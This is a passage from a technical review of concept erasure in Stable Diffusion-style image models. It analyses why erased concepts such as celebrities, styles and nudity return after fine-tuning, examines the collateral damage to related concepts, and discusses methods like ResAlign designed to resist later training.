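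The researchers erased a clause in three ways and then trained the network only on the other clauses. They counted a clause as recovered once the network recognised at least 80% of its examples. Distance is the cosine distance between the new and original weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

| Erasure | Distance from the original weights | Median passes to recovery | Not recovered within 60 passes |
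|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 37 | 54% |
| Task Vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 0.99 to 1.01 | – | 100% |

The first two methods left the weights almost unchanged, and the clause often returned even though the new data contained no examples of it. The distilled networks never recovered it in this test. These results do not establish that larger weight changes make an erasure last longer. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one without examples of the clause, so the new network had probably never learned it. Gradient ascent left the weights closer to the originals than Task Vector did, yet its erasures lasted better.

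To separate reversal from drift, Kodama and colleagues looked at each neuron's weights for a clause and calculated how much of the change during later training lay along the same line as the change made by the erasure. After Task Vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, this share averaged 0.99 to 1.00 for the erased clauses. A random change would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables. Kodama and colleagues conclude that drift explains the recovery poorly.

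This measure doesn't distinguish between weights that moved back and weights that moved farther away, although the clause's return suggests that they moved back. The score may also be high for reasons unrelated to the erasure, because the variables in a clause all play the same role and training may raise or lower their weights together. Unerased clauses scored almost as high, at 0.96 to 0.99. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the weights changed in a directed way than that they reversed the erasure, and it used a network far simpler than Stable Diffusion.

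### A linear diffusion model

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on overlap between the erased concept and the new training. They replace the neural network with a single matrix W and study one noise level at a time. A noisy picture is

x = √α · x₀ + √(1 − α) · ε

where α is the ᾱₜ of the earlier formula. The model predicts the noise as Wx, and training minimises the average of ‖Wx − ε‖².

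Their argument uses three definitions:

- C is the erased subspace, the set of directions that make up the concept. The matrix P_C projects a vector onto C, keeping the part that lies in those directions.
- S is the fine-tuning subspace, the set of directions that the gradients from the new pictures span. P_S projects onto S.
- The overlap is γ = λ_min(P_S P_C P_S), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. It describes the direction in S that has least in common with C.

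They treat an erasure as successful if P_C W = 0, meaning that the model predicts no noise along C. From this they state a lower bound on the part of the gradient that lies in C:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ

A further bound concerns the resulting change in the weights:

‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ / (αλ_max + 1 − α)

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the new pictures along any direction in C. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, that the effect is strongest when noise is high, and that low variance along C can amplify it.

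The gradient doesn't need a bound, because a few lines of algebra give its exact value. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the new pictures, with pixel values centred on zero. Then

∇L = 2E[(Wx − ε)xᵀ] = 2W(αΣ + (1 − α)I) − 2√(1 − α) · I

The last term comes from the noise that x contains. Projecting onto C and setting P_C W = 0 leaves

P_C ∇L = −2√(1 − α) · P_C

The gradient doesn't depend on Σ or S, so it is the same whether the new pictures show celebrities, Pokémon or blank paper. It is nonzero at every noise level with α below 1. In this model, ordinary training therefore moves the weights away from the erased state, even without any overlap.

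### Problems with the bounds

The bounds don't support the claim that any overlap makes resurgence inevitable, because γ can be zero even when the overlap is large. For example, in three dimensions, let C be the first axis and S the plane of the first two axes. S contains all of C, but it also contains the second axis, which is perpendicular to C, so γ = 0 and the bound only guarantees a gradient of at least zero.

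The same thing happens whenever S has more dimensions than C. This is the normal case in this model because random noise in the training examples produces gradients in every direction, making S the whole space. Taken literally as the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix, γ is zero unless C is also the whole space. The gradient bound is correct but gives no guarantee in practice.

The bound on the weight change also has the wrong constant. The proof in the appendix divides the gradient by 2(αλ_max + 1 − α), which cancels the 2 in the numerator and gives half the value that the main text states. A one-dimensional example confirms the appendix. Let C and S be the same line, so that γ = 1, and let the new pictures have variance λ along it. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weight:

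w = √(1 − α) / (αλ + 1 − α)

At α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the actual change from the erased value of 0 is 0.71. The bound in the main text would require a change of at least 1.41, twice as much. Suriyakumar and colleagues also state the bound for any update within C, but their proof covers only the best step along the gradient, and shorter steps can be arbitrarily small.

### A larger weight is not the concept's return

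The linear model raises a more basic problem, because a growing weight along C doesn't mean that the model draws the concept again. The weight determines how much noise the model predicts, and subtracting that noise gives its estimate of the clean picture:

estimate of x₀ = (x − √(1 − α) · wx) / √α

The table uses α = 0.5 and a noisy input of 1 along a direction in C:

| Weight | Meaning | Predicted noise | Estimated picture |
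|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Erased" state | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.71 | Best weight for pictures with variance 1 along C | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.41 | Best weight for pictures with variance 0 along C | 1.41 | 0 |

A model with weight 0 leaves all the noise along direction C in the picture. If the new pictures contain nothing along C, training raises the weight to 1.41, and the model removes everything in that direction. The weight changes most when the model ends up drawing nothing along C, so a large update is not enough by itself to show amplified resurgence.

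A better definition of erasure in this model would be a weight of 1/√(1 − α) along C, or 1.41 in the example. The model would then always leave that direction empty. The same algebra gives

P_C ∇L = 2α P_C Σ / √(1 − α)

The gradient is zero when the new pictures have no variation along C. When they do vary along C, training lowers the weight again and the direction starts to reappear in the model's pictures. At α = 0.5, with variance λ in a single direction, the gradient is 1.41λ. The overlap between the new pictures and C now affects the result, as Suriyakumar and colleagues intended. This fits the KAIST finding that training on pictures closer to nudity brought back more nudity.

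Even with this change, the linear model can't show how a network recovers something it learned earlier. Its loss has only one minimum at a given noise level, so the original and erased models would reach the same weights after enough training on the same pictures. Anything the final model generates along C would come from the new data. But in the celebrity experiment, the model again generated faces that weren't in the new pictures, so it must have kept some information about them. A deep network can do this because it stores what it learned across many layers and uses the same features for many concepts.

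The linear model also has no prompt, so it can't represent an edit that breaks the link between a name and a face. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models. *AEGIS* gives theoretical guarantees based on similar simplifications, but describes them as design guidance because the real training loss is not convex.

### How close the weights are to the originals

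Erasure methods try to change a model as little as possible so that it keeps its other abilities. The edited weights may therefore stay close to the original ones, in which case a small further change could restore the erased concept. This explanation is plausible, but direct measurements of that distance are lacking for erased image models.

An edited model's closeness to the original can make a reversal quick, but it doesn't explain why further training would move the weights back. UCE changes about 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion. A random change to that many weights would have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.0002 with the direction back to the original, so random drift would have to be enormous to undo the edit by that route. Something else must steer training in that direction.

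The size of an edit is a poor guide to its durability. UCE changes a far smaller share of the model than ESD, according to counts by Li and colleagues, yet UCE is much more durable. Those counts come from a different experiment and measure how many weights changed, not how far each one moved. Still, they make it unlikely that erased concepts return simply because the edits were small.

### Which weights the erasure changed

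There is stronger evidence that resurgence depends on which weights are edited. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the weights that ESD trained and found that including cross-attention reduced resurgence the most.

Aladawi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. They erased Van Gogh's style and golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the models on pictures that were closely related to the erased concept at first and less so later. They tested the models at checkpoints 0 to 9. They counted a concept as having returned once a classifier found it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. The methods they compared included Receler, which adds small adapters and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

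| Erasure | Van Gogh | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u (outside cross-attention) | Returned at checkpoint 6 | Returned at checkpoint 1 |
| ESD-x (only cross-attention) | Did not return | Returned at checkpoint 4 |
| UCE | Did not return | Erasure failed |
| Receler | Did not return | Did not return |

For both concepts, ESD erasure lasted longer when applied to cross-attention than with ESD-u. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to ESD-u changing the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, so later training can directly reverse the erasure. But fine-tuning the whole U-Net also updates cross-attention, so shared weights can't be the full explanation.

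Their account of ESD-x is also hard to test because it can explain either outcome. They say the Van Gogh style did not return because the exact link between text and picture is hard to restore, but golf balls did because the visual knowledge was still in place and training only had to restore that link. They add that a style depends on many parts of the network at once, whereas an object depends on fewer. The sparse-autoencoder audit gives this some support, since changing a few features brought back most objects but few styles. However, the experiment tested only one style and one object, so it can't establish a general difference between styles and objects.

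These results also show that an edit to cross-attention can leave a concept almost intact elsewhere in the network and still keep the concept's name from producing it through a good deal of ordinary training. In the audit by Lu and colleagues, inputs found by search brought concepts back more often after ESD-x than after ESD-u, and most often after UCE. Under later training, the order is nearly reversed.

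*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. During training, its method checks whether the concept stays absent when the cross-attention weights are reset to their original values. An edit confined to cross-attention can't pass this check, because resetting those weights restores the whole original model, so the method also edits self-attention. Passing the check doesn't establish that the erasure will survive later training.

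### Why UCE lasts

UCE is difficult to explain in any of these ways. The linear model pushes every erased state away from where it started, whatever method produced it. The closeness explanation suggests that a small edit should be fragile. The edit's location helps explain UCE, but ESD also edited cross-attention in the main celebrity experiment and lost 95% of its effect.

UCE also held when Suriyakumar and colleagues fully fine-tuned the weights it had edited. Their scores for the erased celebrities were as follows:

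| Celebrities erased | Before later training | After training cross-attention | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

They suggest that UCE may be robust because it edits only cross-attention. The experiments in the table don't test this, because they kept the erasure in the same place and varied only the later training. They do rule out the explanation that UCE survives only because later training doesn't change the weights it edited.

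Reversal can accommodate UCE if one considers what the later training has to correct. In a key or value matrix, a training step for one word with text vector e changes the weights by

ΔW = −ηδeᵀ

where δ is the error signal that reaches the matrix's output. For an erased name with vector n, the output therefore changes by −ηδ(eᵀn). If the two vectors have nothing in common, nothing happens to the erased name. If they are similar, as two celebrities' names may be, its output moves in the direction −δ, which corrects the model's error on the new picture.

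UCE's formula is explicitly designed to keep the outputs for other names unchanged. A model edited this way should make roughly the same errors on new celebrities as the original did, and there is no particular reason to expect that correcting those errors would restore an erased face. ESD's loss has no such protection. If erasing 100 famous names also weakens the model's response to other famous names, training on ten of those other names has to repair that response, and the repair may extend to the erased names.

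This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that ESD's erasures became less durable as the number of erased celebrities grew, while UCE's did not. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related argument that a robust update to a text model should concentrate on the weights that matter for the forgotten material and avoid those that matter for the rest. Adding UCE's protection for other names to ESD and repeating the celebrity experiment would test the conjecture directly.

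The account also suggests that UCE should do worse on abstract concepts such as unsafe content. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that cross-attention edits suit these less well than concepts tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name. Many ordinary words can contribute to an unsafe picture, so later training is more likely to change the outputs that the edit relies on. This is consistent with what He and colleagues found when they trained a UCE model with LoRA on Naruto pictures and unsafe content partly returned.

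None of this protects UCE against training on the erased objects themselves, which brought them back in the tests by Liu and Zhang.

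## Collateral loss: what else the model loses

UCE protects other names mainly to limit collateral loss, though this may also help its erasures last. An edit that stops a model from generating images in Van Gogh's style can also weaken Monet's style or alter an unrelated image, such as a picture of a kitchen.

### Four kinds of loss

People who use an edited model can lose four different things, and each needs its own test:

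| Loss | Example after erasing Van Gogh's style | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near concepts | Monet's style becomes less recognisable | Classifier accuracy or FID on related concepts |
| Distant concepts | Pictures of dogs get worse | The same measures on unrelated concepts |
| Overall quality | Pictures of all kinds look less realistic or match their prompts less well | FID and CLIP score on thousands of everyday captions |
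| Changed images | A kitchen looks as good as before but has a different layout | LPIPS or SSIM between images from the same prompt and starting noise |

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the patterns of light and dark in two images, and a higher value means they are more alike. In their tests of PAIR, Kim and colleagues found a close correlation between SSIM and LPIPS (−0.98). The correlation is negative because a higher LPIPS value means the images are less alike.

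### What an average can hide

Researchers usually check for collateral loss with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Text Prompts* that most of these captions have little to do with the erased concept. If 50 of 10,000 captions mention a camera and the CLIP score for those images drops by ten points, the average falls by only 0.05.

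Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion and checked whether the model could still draw objects with a similar shape or use. They ran a similar test after erasing tench. The methods they tested include their own, TICoE, and Co-Erasing, which trains on pictures of the unwanted concept as well as its name. The FID and CLIP scores below are for the models with guns erased.

| Method | FID | CLIP score | Cameras kept (guns erased) | Umbrellas kept (guns erased) | Goldfish kept (tench erased) |
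|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 92.5% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| ESD | 31.76 | 0.302 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 75.9% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 0.312 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 59.6% |
| SPM | 33.43 | 0.310 | 86.4% | 90.7% | 74.1% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 0.304 | 39.7% | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| TICoE | 30.86 | 0.304 | 92.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

UCE and Co-Erasing have almost the same FID, but UCE kept 87% of cameras and Co-Erasing only 40%. The CLIP score is no better a guide to this loss, since Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same score. The percentages seem to rest on only about 50 images per object, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between 87% and 40% is far too large to be chance.

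FID also misses changes to individual images because it compares whole sets. If a model drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt, the full set could look the same as before. In the KAIST experiments, Kim, Choi and colleagues measured an FID of 17.97 for ESD with full fine-tuning and 17.95 with LoRA, compared with 16.54 for the original model. LPIPS was 0.161 with full fine-tuning and 0.186 with LoRA, so LoRA changed the images about 16% more. But LoRA also erased more, leaving 3.9% of images unsafe, compared with 9.2% for full fine-tuning. The larger changes may therefore be due to the stronger erasure and not to rank.

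An edited model can even get a better FID than the original. These are results from Kim and colleagues for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Nudity left | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.0% | 17.56 | 26.48 | – |
| ESD | 8.0% | 18.65 | 25.32 | 74.6 |
| SPM | 25.0% | 18.15 | 26.35 | 80.7 |
| RECE | 6.3% | 17.52 | 26.00 | 72.0 |
| Co-Erasing | 8.3% | 21.94 | 25.40 | 67.2 |
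| MACE | 2.7% | 18.36 | 23.98 | 70.5 |
| PAIR | 2.7% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.1 |

PAIR lowered FID, measured here as distance from real photographs, from 17.56 to 16.93. The images became more like photographs, but this doesn't show that they stayed the same. They also matched their prompts less well, as the CLIP score fell by 1.38 points. When Kim and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, FID fell again, to 16.90, and they took this as a sign that unrelated concepts were unaffected. That conclusion is safer for Van Gogh because the CLIP score barely changed, at 26.43.

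MACE shows the same problem from the other side. Its FID is better than ESD's, yet it has the lowest CLIP score of all.

The SSIM column also needs careful reading, because Kim and colleagues computed it on prompts that tend to produce nudity. Successful erasure has to change some of those images, which lowers SSIM, and a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. SPM has the highest SSIM and also left by far the most nudity. When Kim and colleagues replaced all of PAIR's training pairs with faulty ones, SSIM rose from 75.1 to 78.1, but the nudity rate rose from 2.7% to 11.3%.

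### Why related concepts suffer most

A rank-one edit shows how erasing one concept spreads to its neighbours. Let a be the text vector of the erased concept, scaled to length 1, and b its anchor. The redirection edit described earlier is

W″ = W + W(b − a)aᵀ

For any text vector x, it changes the output by

W(b − a) · (aᵀx)

If x also has length 1, then aᵀx is its cosine similarity to the erased concept. The concept itself has a similarity of 1 and receives the whole edit. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.6 receives 60% of it, and a vector at right angles receives nothing. Related words suffer most of the damage because their vectors are similar to the concept's. If text vectors were random, a rank-one edit would hardly affect any other word, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of only about 0.03.

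A developer can protect a neighbour n by replacing aᵀ with a different row vector uᵀ. It has to satisfy uᵀa = 1, so that the concept still receives the full edit, and uᵀn = 0, so that the neighbour receives none. If c is the similarity between a and n, the shortest solution is

u = (a − cn) / (1 − c²)

The size of the edit grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the similarity. Compared with a similarity of zero, the edit has to be 1.25 times as large at 0.6 and 3.2 times as large at 0.95.

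The larger edit can damage concepts that nobody thought to put on the protected list. Suppose the erased concept is a = (1, 0) and the protected neighbour is n = (0.6, 0.8), which gives u = (1, −0.75). The original edit didn't affect a third word with the vector (0, 1), because it was at right angles to a. That word now receives −75% of the edit, and would receive about −300% if the neighbour's similarity to a were 0.95. A longer list doesn't necessarily solve this, because each entry restricts u further. If a is a linear combination of the protected vectors, no edit can erase a and leave all of them unchanged.

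A real network behaves differently from this calculation. In the text encoder, words influence one another, so the similarity between two concepts varies with the prompt. The edited keys then pass through a softmax, and the result passes through many more layers and sampling steps. A neighbouring concept that receives 60% of the edit may therefore look unchanged or turn into something else.

Visual similarity also matters. When Co-Erasing removed guns, the share of umbrellas fell from 96% to 56%, although the two words have little in common. Li and colleagues explain that a method trained on pictures can learn to suppress a shape or pose along with the concept. UCE, which edits only the text side, did little harm to umbrellas and cameras but lost more goldfish than ESD did. This is consistent with "goldfish" being close to "tench" in the text encoder, but two erased concepts are too few to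 confirm it.

### Near and distant concepts in wider tests

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, tests near and distant concepts separately. Kim and colleagues used it to erase 50 styles, one at a time, and compared PAIR with the benchmark's published results for older methods:

| Method | Erased style gone | Other styles recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
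| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| PAIR | 99.0% | 90.3% | 93.1% |

ESD and EraseDiff damaged other styles much more than objects, as the rank-one example would suggest. Concept Ablation and SPM preserved other styles best, but partly because they erased little. SPM damaged objects more than any other method in the table, even though it trains the smallest adapters and removed only 61% of the styles.

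*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) measures the loss more finely, by calculating FID separately for each kept concept. A lower FID means the edited model's pictures of that concept stayed closer to the original model's. After SPM erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, other cartoon characters changed more than other kinds of subjects did. FID was 33.1 for Mickey Mouse and 34.7 for SpongeBob, compared with 19.6 for dogs and 18.3 for legislators.

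The painters most similar to the erased one are not always the ones whose images change most. When SPM erased Van Gogh, FID was 32.3 for Monet but 61.5 for Caravaggio, who worked almost three centuries earlier than Van Gogh and in a very different style. A developer who tested only the painters that seem closest to Van Gogh would have missed the larger change.

FID for a concept can be high even when the model can still draw it. After MACE erased Bruce Lee, FID for Anne Hathaway was 75.1, but the CLIP score between her name and the pictures hardly changed, from 31.96 to 31.91. The model still seems to have drawn her, but in different pictures. This loss belongs with the changed images in the first table, and it matters far less to most users than losing her face would.

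Upman and colleagues took the scores for MACE, SPM and the other older methods from the evaluation of an earlier method, AdaVD, instead of rerunning the methods. In one row, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway have exactly the same two scores, which looks like a copying error. The broad differences between methods are more reliable than any single number.

Benchmarks from 2025 test for side effects more systematically. *EMMA* (2025) combines 13 metrics and tests retention on random concepts from the same domain and on concepts similar to the target. It also checks whether the edit changes the model's social biases. Image quality wouldn't reveal such a change, because pictures of doctors could look as good as before while showing fewer women. EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), uses language models to find concepts entangled with the erased one and includes human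 judgements of the resulting images.

Designers of such benchmarks still have to decide which neighbouring concepts a model should keep. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced Van Gogh's style after SPM had been used to erase it. This would count as a success if the test treats "starry night" as a neighbour to preserve, but as a failure if it treats the phrase as another name for the style.

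### Erasing more than one concept

Small effects on a kept concept can add up as a developer erases more concepts. Suppose ten unwanted characters have text vectors at right angles to one another, and "dog" has a similarity of 0.1 to each. If rank-one edits redirect all ten to the same anchor b, each edit adds 10% of the anchor's output to the output for "dog", and together they add 100%.

Upman and colleagues report FID for three kept concepts after erasing Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. CARE is their own method.

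| Method | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 29.7 → 39.6 → 51.2 | 27.8 → 30.6 → 31.6 | 27.4 → 27.5 → 30.0 |
| SPM | 23.9 → 31.8 → 39.8 | 19.6 → 22.0 → 22.7 | 18.3 → 23.7 → 25.3 |
| MACE | 82.0 → 110.7 → 99.7 | 43.3 → 52.1 → 47.5 | 66.0 → 77.1 → 70.4 |
| CARE | 4.7 → 5.0 → 6.9 | 2.0 → 2.2 → 2.3 | 5.3 → 5.3 → 5.6 |

SPM did more damage with each character it erased. FID rose by 67% for Pikachu, another cartoon character, but by only 16% for dogs. If this trend continued, erasing many characters would seriously damage the remaining ones. Loading only the adapters that a prompt needs, as DyME does, would avoid some of that damage.

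MACE, by contrast, did most of its damage when erasing the first character, and erasing a third reduced FID for all three kept concepts. FID for SpongeBob was 111.9 when MACE erased only Snoopy, but 51.5 when it also erased Mickey Mouse. There is no obvious reason why a second erasure should halve the damage, so the exact values probably depend a good deal on the training run. The test also covers only three erased characters, while MACE can handle 100 concepts.

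Kim and colleagues erased nudity and Van Gogh's style together. They report that PAIR's image quality hardly changed, and the FID of 16.86 is consistent with this. But the CLIP score fell by 1.91 points, to 24.57. Erasing nudity alone had lowered it by 1.38 points and erasing the style alone by 0.05, so the combined drop was larger than the sum of the two. MACE's CLIP score fell by 2.50 points for nudity alone and by 3.03 for both, to 23.45.

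### Choosing an anchor and a list to protect

The choice of anchor affects the neighbours as well as the erased concept. In the rank-one example, every change to a neighbour is a multiple of W(b − a), so the damage depends on how far the anchor lies from the concept. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is 0.63 when their similarity is 0.8 and 1.41 when it is 0. If W scales all directions equally, the more distant anchor shifts every neighbour more than twice as far.

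In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased ten concepts with the same algorithm and settings, varying only the kind of anchor. Unrelated anchors suppressed the erased concept well but did the most damage, both to nearby concepts and to a wider pool. Anchors that overlapped with the erased concept did less damage but left more of that concept in place. Erasure generally damaged nearby concepts much more than random ones.

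Zhang and colleagues recommend what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same category as the erased concept but lack its defining features. A rabbit might serve for a cat. These anchors had the best average on a score that Zhang and colleagues designed for the purpose:

score = min(S/τ, 1) · (1 − D)

S is the strength of the suppression, τ the level of suppression that counts as sufficient, and D the damage to other concepts. With τ = 0.8, an anchor with S = 0.9 and D = 0.3 scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.70, and a gentler one with S = 0.6 and D = 0.1 scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Once suppression reaches τ, only reducing damage can improve the score, so the ranking of anchors depends on the τ the researchers choose.

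*Bi-Erasing* (2025) similarly attributes excessive damage to methods that only push the model away from a concept. It adds images that guide the model towards something acceptable, but acknowledges that suitable guiding concepts are still hard to find.

Other methods protect neighbouring concepts by choosing more carefully what to remove. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calculates an edit in seconds, without training, and explicitly limits how much the edit affects other concepts. It reports preserving those concepts better than earlier methods on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX.

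CARE applies the idea to the value vectors in cross-attention while the model generates an image. Its predecessor, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each value that lies along t, the value vector of the erased concept. The trouble is that Bruce Lee's vector also contains features that all faces share. CARE therefore collects the value vectors of M kept concepts as the rows of a matrix B, and subtracts along a different direction:

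d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share. The number γ controls how much they shrink, and a very large γ gives AdaVD again.

With the vectors from the rank-one example and γ close to 0, d points along (0.64, −0.48), perpendicular to the neighbour's vector. Subtracting at full strength leaves the neighbour unchanged and turns the erased concept from (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the neighbour's vector. CARE avoids the larger edit the earlier solution needed, but only by leaving in place the part of the concept shared with the neighbour.

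Upman and colleagues found that this improved both erasure and preservation when they erased Bruce Lee. The CLIP score for his name fell from 20.7 with AdaVD to 18.4 with CARE, which indicates stronger erasure, while FID for Tom Cruise fell from 13.1 to 5.9. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE preserved every other character better than AdaVD but erased Mickey less strongly. Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD, compared with 26.6 for the unedited model.

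Too much protection prevents the erasure altogether. In a smaller test, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 30.0 at γ = 0.1, close to the unedited model's 30.8, and 17.2 at γ = 0.2. This change is abrupt, although Upman and colleagues describe γ as a dial between erasing and preserving. Protecting concepts closely related to Bruce Lee weakened the erasure and changed images of Tom Cruise more. CARE leaves the weights untouched, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

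TICoE trains on mixtures of many prompts for the concept, together with reference pictures at several scales, so that the model can learn what separates a gun from a camera. The edited model produced related objects almost as well as the unedited one. But Li and colleagues designed both the method and this test of related objects. When they tested the method's parts separately, they reported only erasure, FID and CLIP scores, so it is unclear which part preserves related objects.

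### Does a low rank protect the rest of the model?

LoRA can change a matrix in only a few directions, so it seems likely to do less damage than full fine-tuning. But its low rank doesn't limit how strongly an update acts along those directions, or how many other concepts share them. Even the rank-one edit above passes on 95% of its effect to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.95.

Kim and colleagues offer the most direct test, since they compared different ways of training with the same two objectives. These are the preservation scores for the nudity experiment whose erasure rates appeared earlier:

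| Weights trained | Objective | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | ESD | 18.65 | 25.32 | 74.6 |
| Plain LoRA | ESD | 20.89 | 25.08 | 74.8 |
| FiDoRA | ESD | 18.63 | 25.44 | 75.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | Paired | 18.63 | 25.71 | 75.1 |
| Plain LoRA | Paired | 19.06 | 24.74 | 73.5 |
| FiDoRA | Paired | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.1 |

Plain LoRA had worse FID and CLIP scores than full fine-tuning under either objective. With the ESD objective, it also erased less, so stronger erasure can't explain the extra damage. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the LoRA runs, but FID typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 between repeated runs of the main methods, much less than the 2.2-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning under ESD.

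The objective made a considerable difference at the same rank. Switching plain LoRA from the ESD objective to the paired one improved FID by 1.8 points but lowered the other two scores. FiDoRA did better than plain LoRA on all three scores under both objectives.

Rank had little effect on collateral loss. When Kim and colleagues raised FiDoRA's rank from 4 to 32, FID stayed about the same and the images became slightly more consistent with the originals, possibly only because erasure was weaker at higher ranks.

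The choice of layers mattered far more. At rank 4 in both cases, FiDoRA had an FID of 16.93 and an SSIM of 75.1 when it adapted only cross-attention. When it adapted only the other layers, FID rose to 21.39 and SSIM fell to 70.5, while the nudity rate barely changed, from 2.7% to 2.0%. The two versions also adapt different numbers of layers, so location may not explain the whole difference. Still, a low-rank adapter in the wrong layers can do more harm than full fine-tuning did in the same experiment.

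Where the training loss is applied can matter as much as which weights change. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested this on the text encoder in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. The existing method Diff-QuickFix, which edits a single matrix in the encoder's first block, cut the share of images containing nudity from 24.8% to 7.1% on a subset of I2P, but gave an LPIPS of 0.34 on ordinary COCO prompts. A variant that pushed the first block's output towards random vectors cut nudity to 0.75% but raised LPIPS to 0.60. The CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.187, so the images matched their prompts much less closely.

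Lee and colleagues argue that the first block handles basic features that many concepts share. Their method, HiRM, still changes only that block, but it applies the loss to the last block's output, where the features have combined into specific concepts. They report that this removes the target concept with little effect on unrelated ones.

Comparing AdaVD with CARE separates the effect of protecting kept concepts from the effect of rank. Both methods subtract a single direction from each value vector, so their edits have the same rank, and neither trains any weights. CARE differs only in using kept concepts to choose that direction, which cut the change to pictures of Tom Cruise by more than half. Similarly, some of the good results that seem to come from SPM's tiny adapters could come from its preservation loss.

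## Methods built to survive fine-tuning, and their cost

Most erasure methods optimise the model as released, but later training moves its weights to values that nobody tested. Since 2024, several groups have designed methods to account for this. Some simulate later training during the erasure, while others keep the erasure separate from the weight changes that later training makes, or try to make unwanted training fail.

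### Simulating the fine-tuning in advance

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced ResAlign in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. It erases sexual content and, at each step of the erasure, estimates how much of that content a user's fine-tuning would bring back. The objective is

minimise over θ: L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

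Here θ is the released weights and θ_FT is those weights after someone has fine-tuned them. L_harm is the ordinary training loss on sexual images with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the model worse at drawing them. R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The term in brackets measures how much fine-tuning restores the model's ability to draw sexual images.

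Harm at release has a weight of 1 − β, and harm after fine-tuning has a weight of β. In one test with β = 0.9, 1.7% of images showed nudity after later training. The rate was 16% with β = 1, which gives harm at release zero weight.

The difficulty lies in θ_FT, which depends on θ through every step of the fine-tuning. Differentiating through all those steps takes so much memory that a single A100 graphics card can handle only three of them. ResAlign therefore replaces the whole process with one equation:

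θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

The first term is lower for weights that fit the user's pictures better. The second penalizes distance from the starting weights θ, and a larger γ weakens this penalty. The minimum of the sum, as a function of θ, is the Moreau envelope of L_FT. The approximation suits short fine-tuning runs, which usually end close to the starting weights.

A model with one weight shows what this gives the developer. Let L_FT(θ′) = 0.25(θ′ − 3)², so that the user's pictures favour a weight of 3, and let γ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

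θ_FT = 1 + θ / 1.5

Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0 to 1. If the developer first changes the weight to 0.3 and fine-tuning then moves it to 1.2, two-thirds of the developer's change survives. Several related methods assume that all of it survives. When Li, Gu and colleagues made that assumption in ResAlign, the nudity rate after later training was 16%, compared with 7% for the full method. The simpler version saved only about eight minutes of computing.

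With many weights, the surviving part of the change depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT. If g is the gradient of L_harm at the fine-tuned weights, the developer needs the vector x that solves

(I + γH)x = g

ResAlign finds it approximately by starting from x = 0 and replacing x with g − γHx five times. In the example, with g = 1, this gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, approaching the exact answer of 0.667. The calculation needs only the final fine-tuned model, so the developer doesn't have to store the intermediate fine-tuning steps. In one dimension, it converges only if γ times the curvature is below 1, which may be one reason Li, Gu and colleagues found large values of γ less stable.

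### Many simulations instead of one

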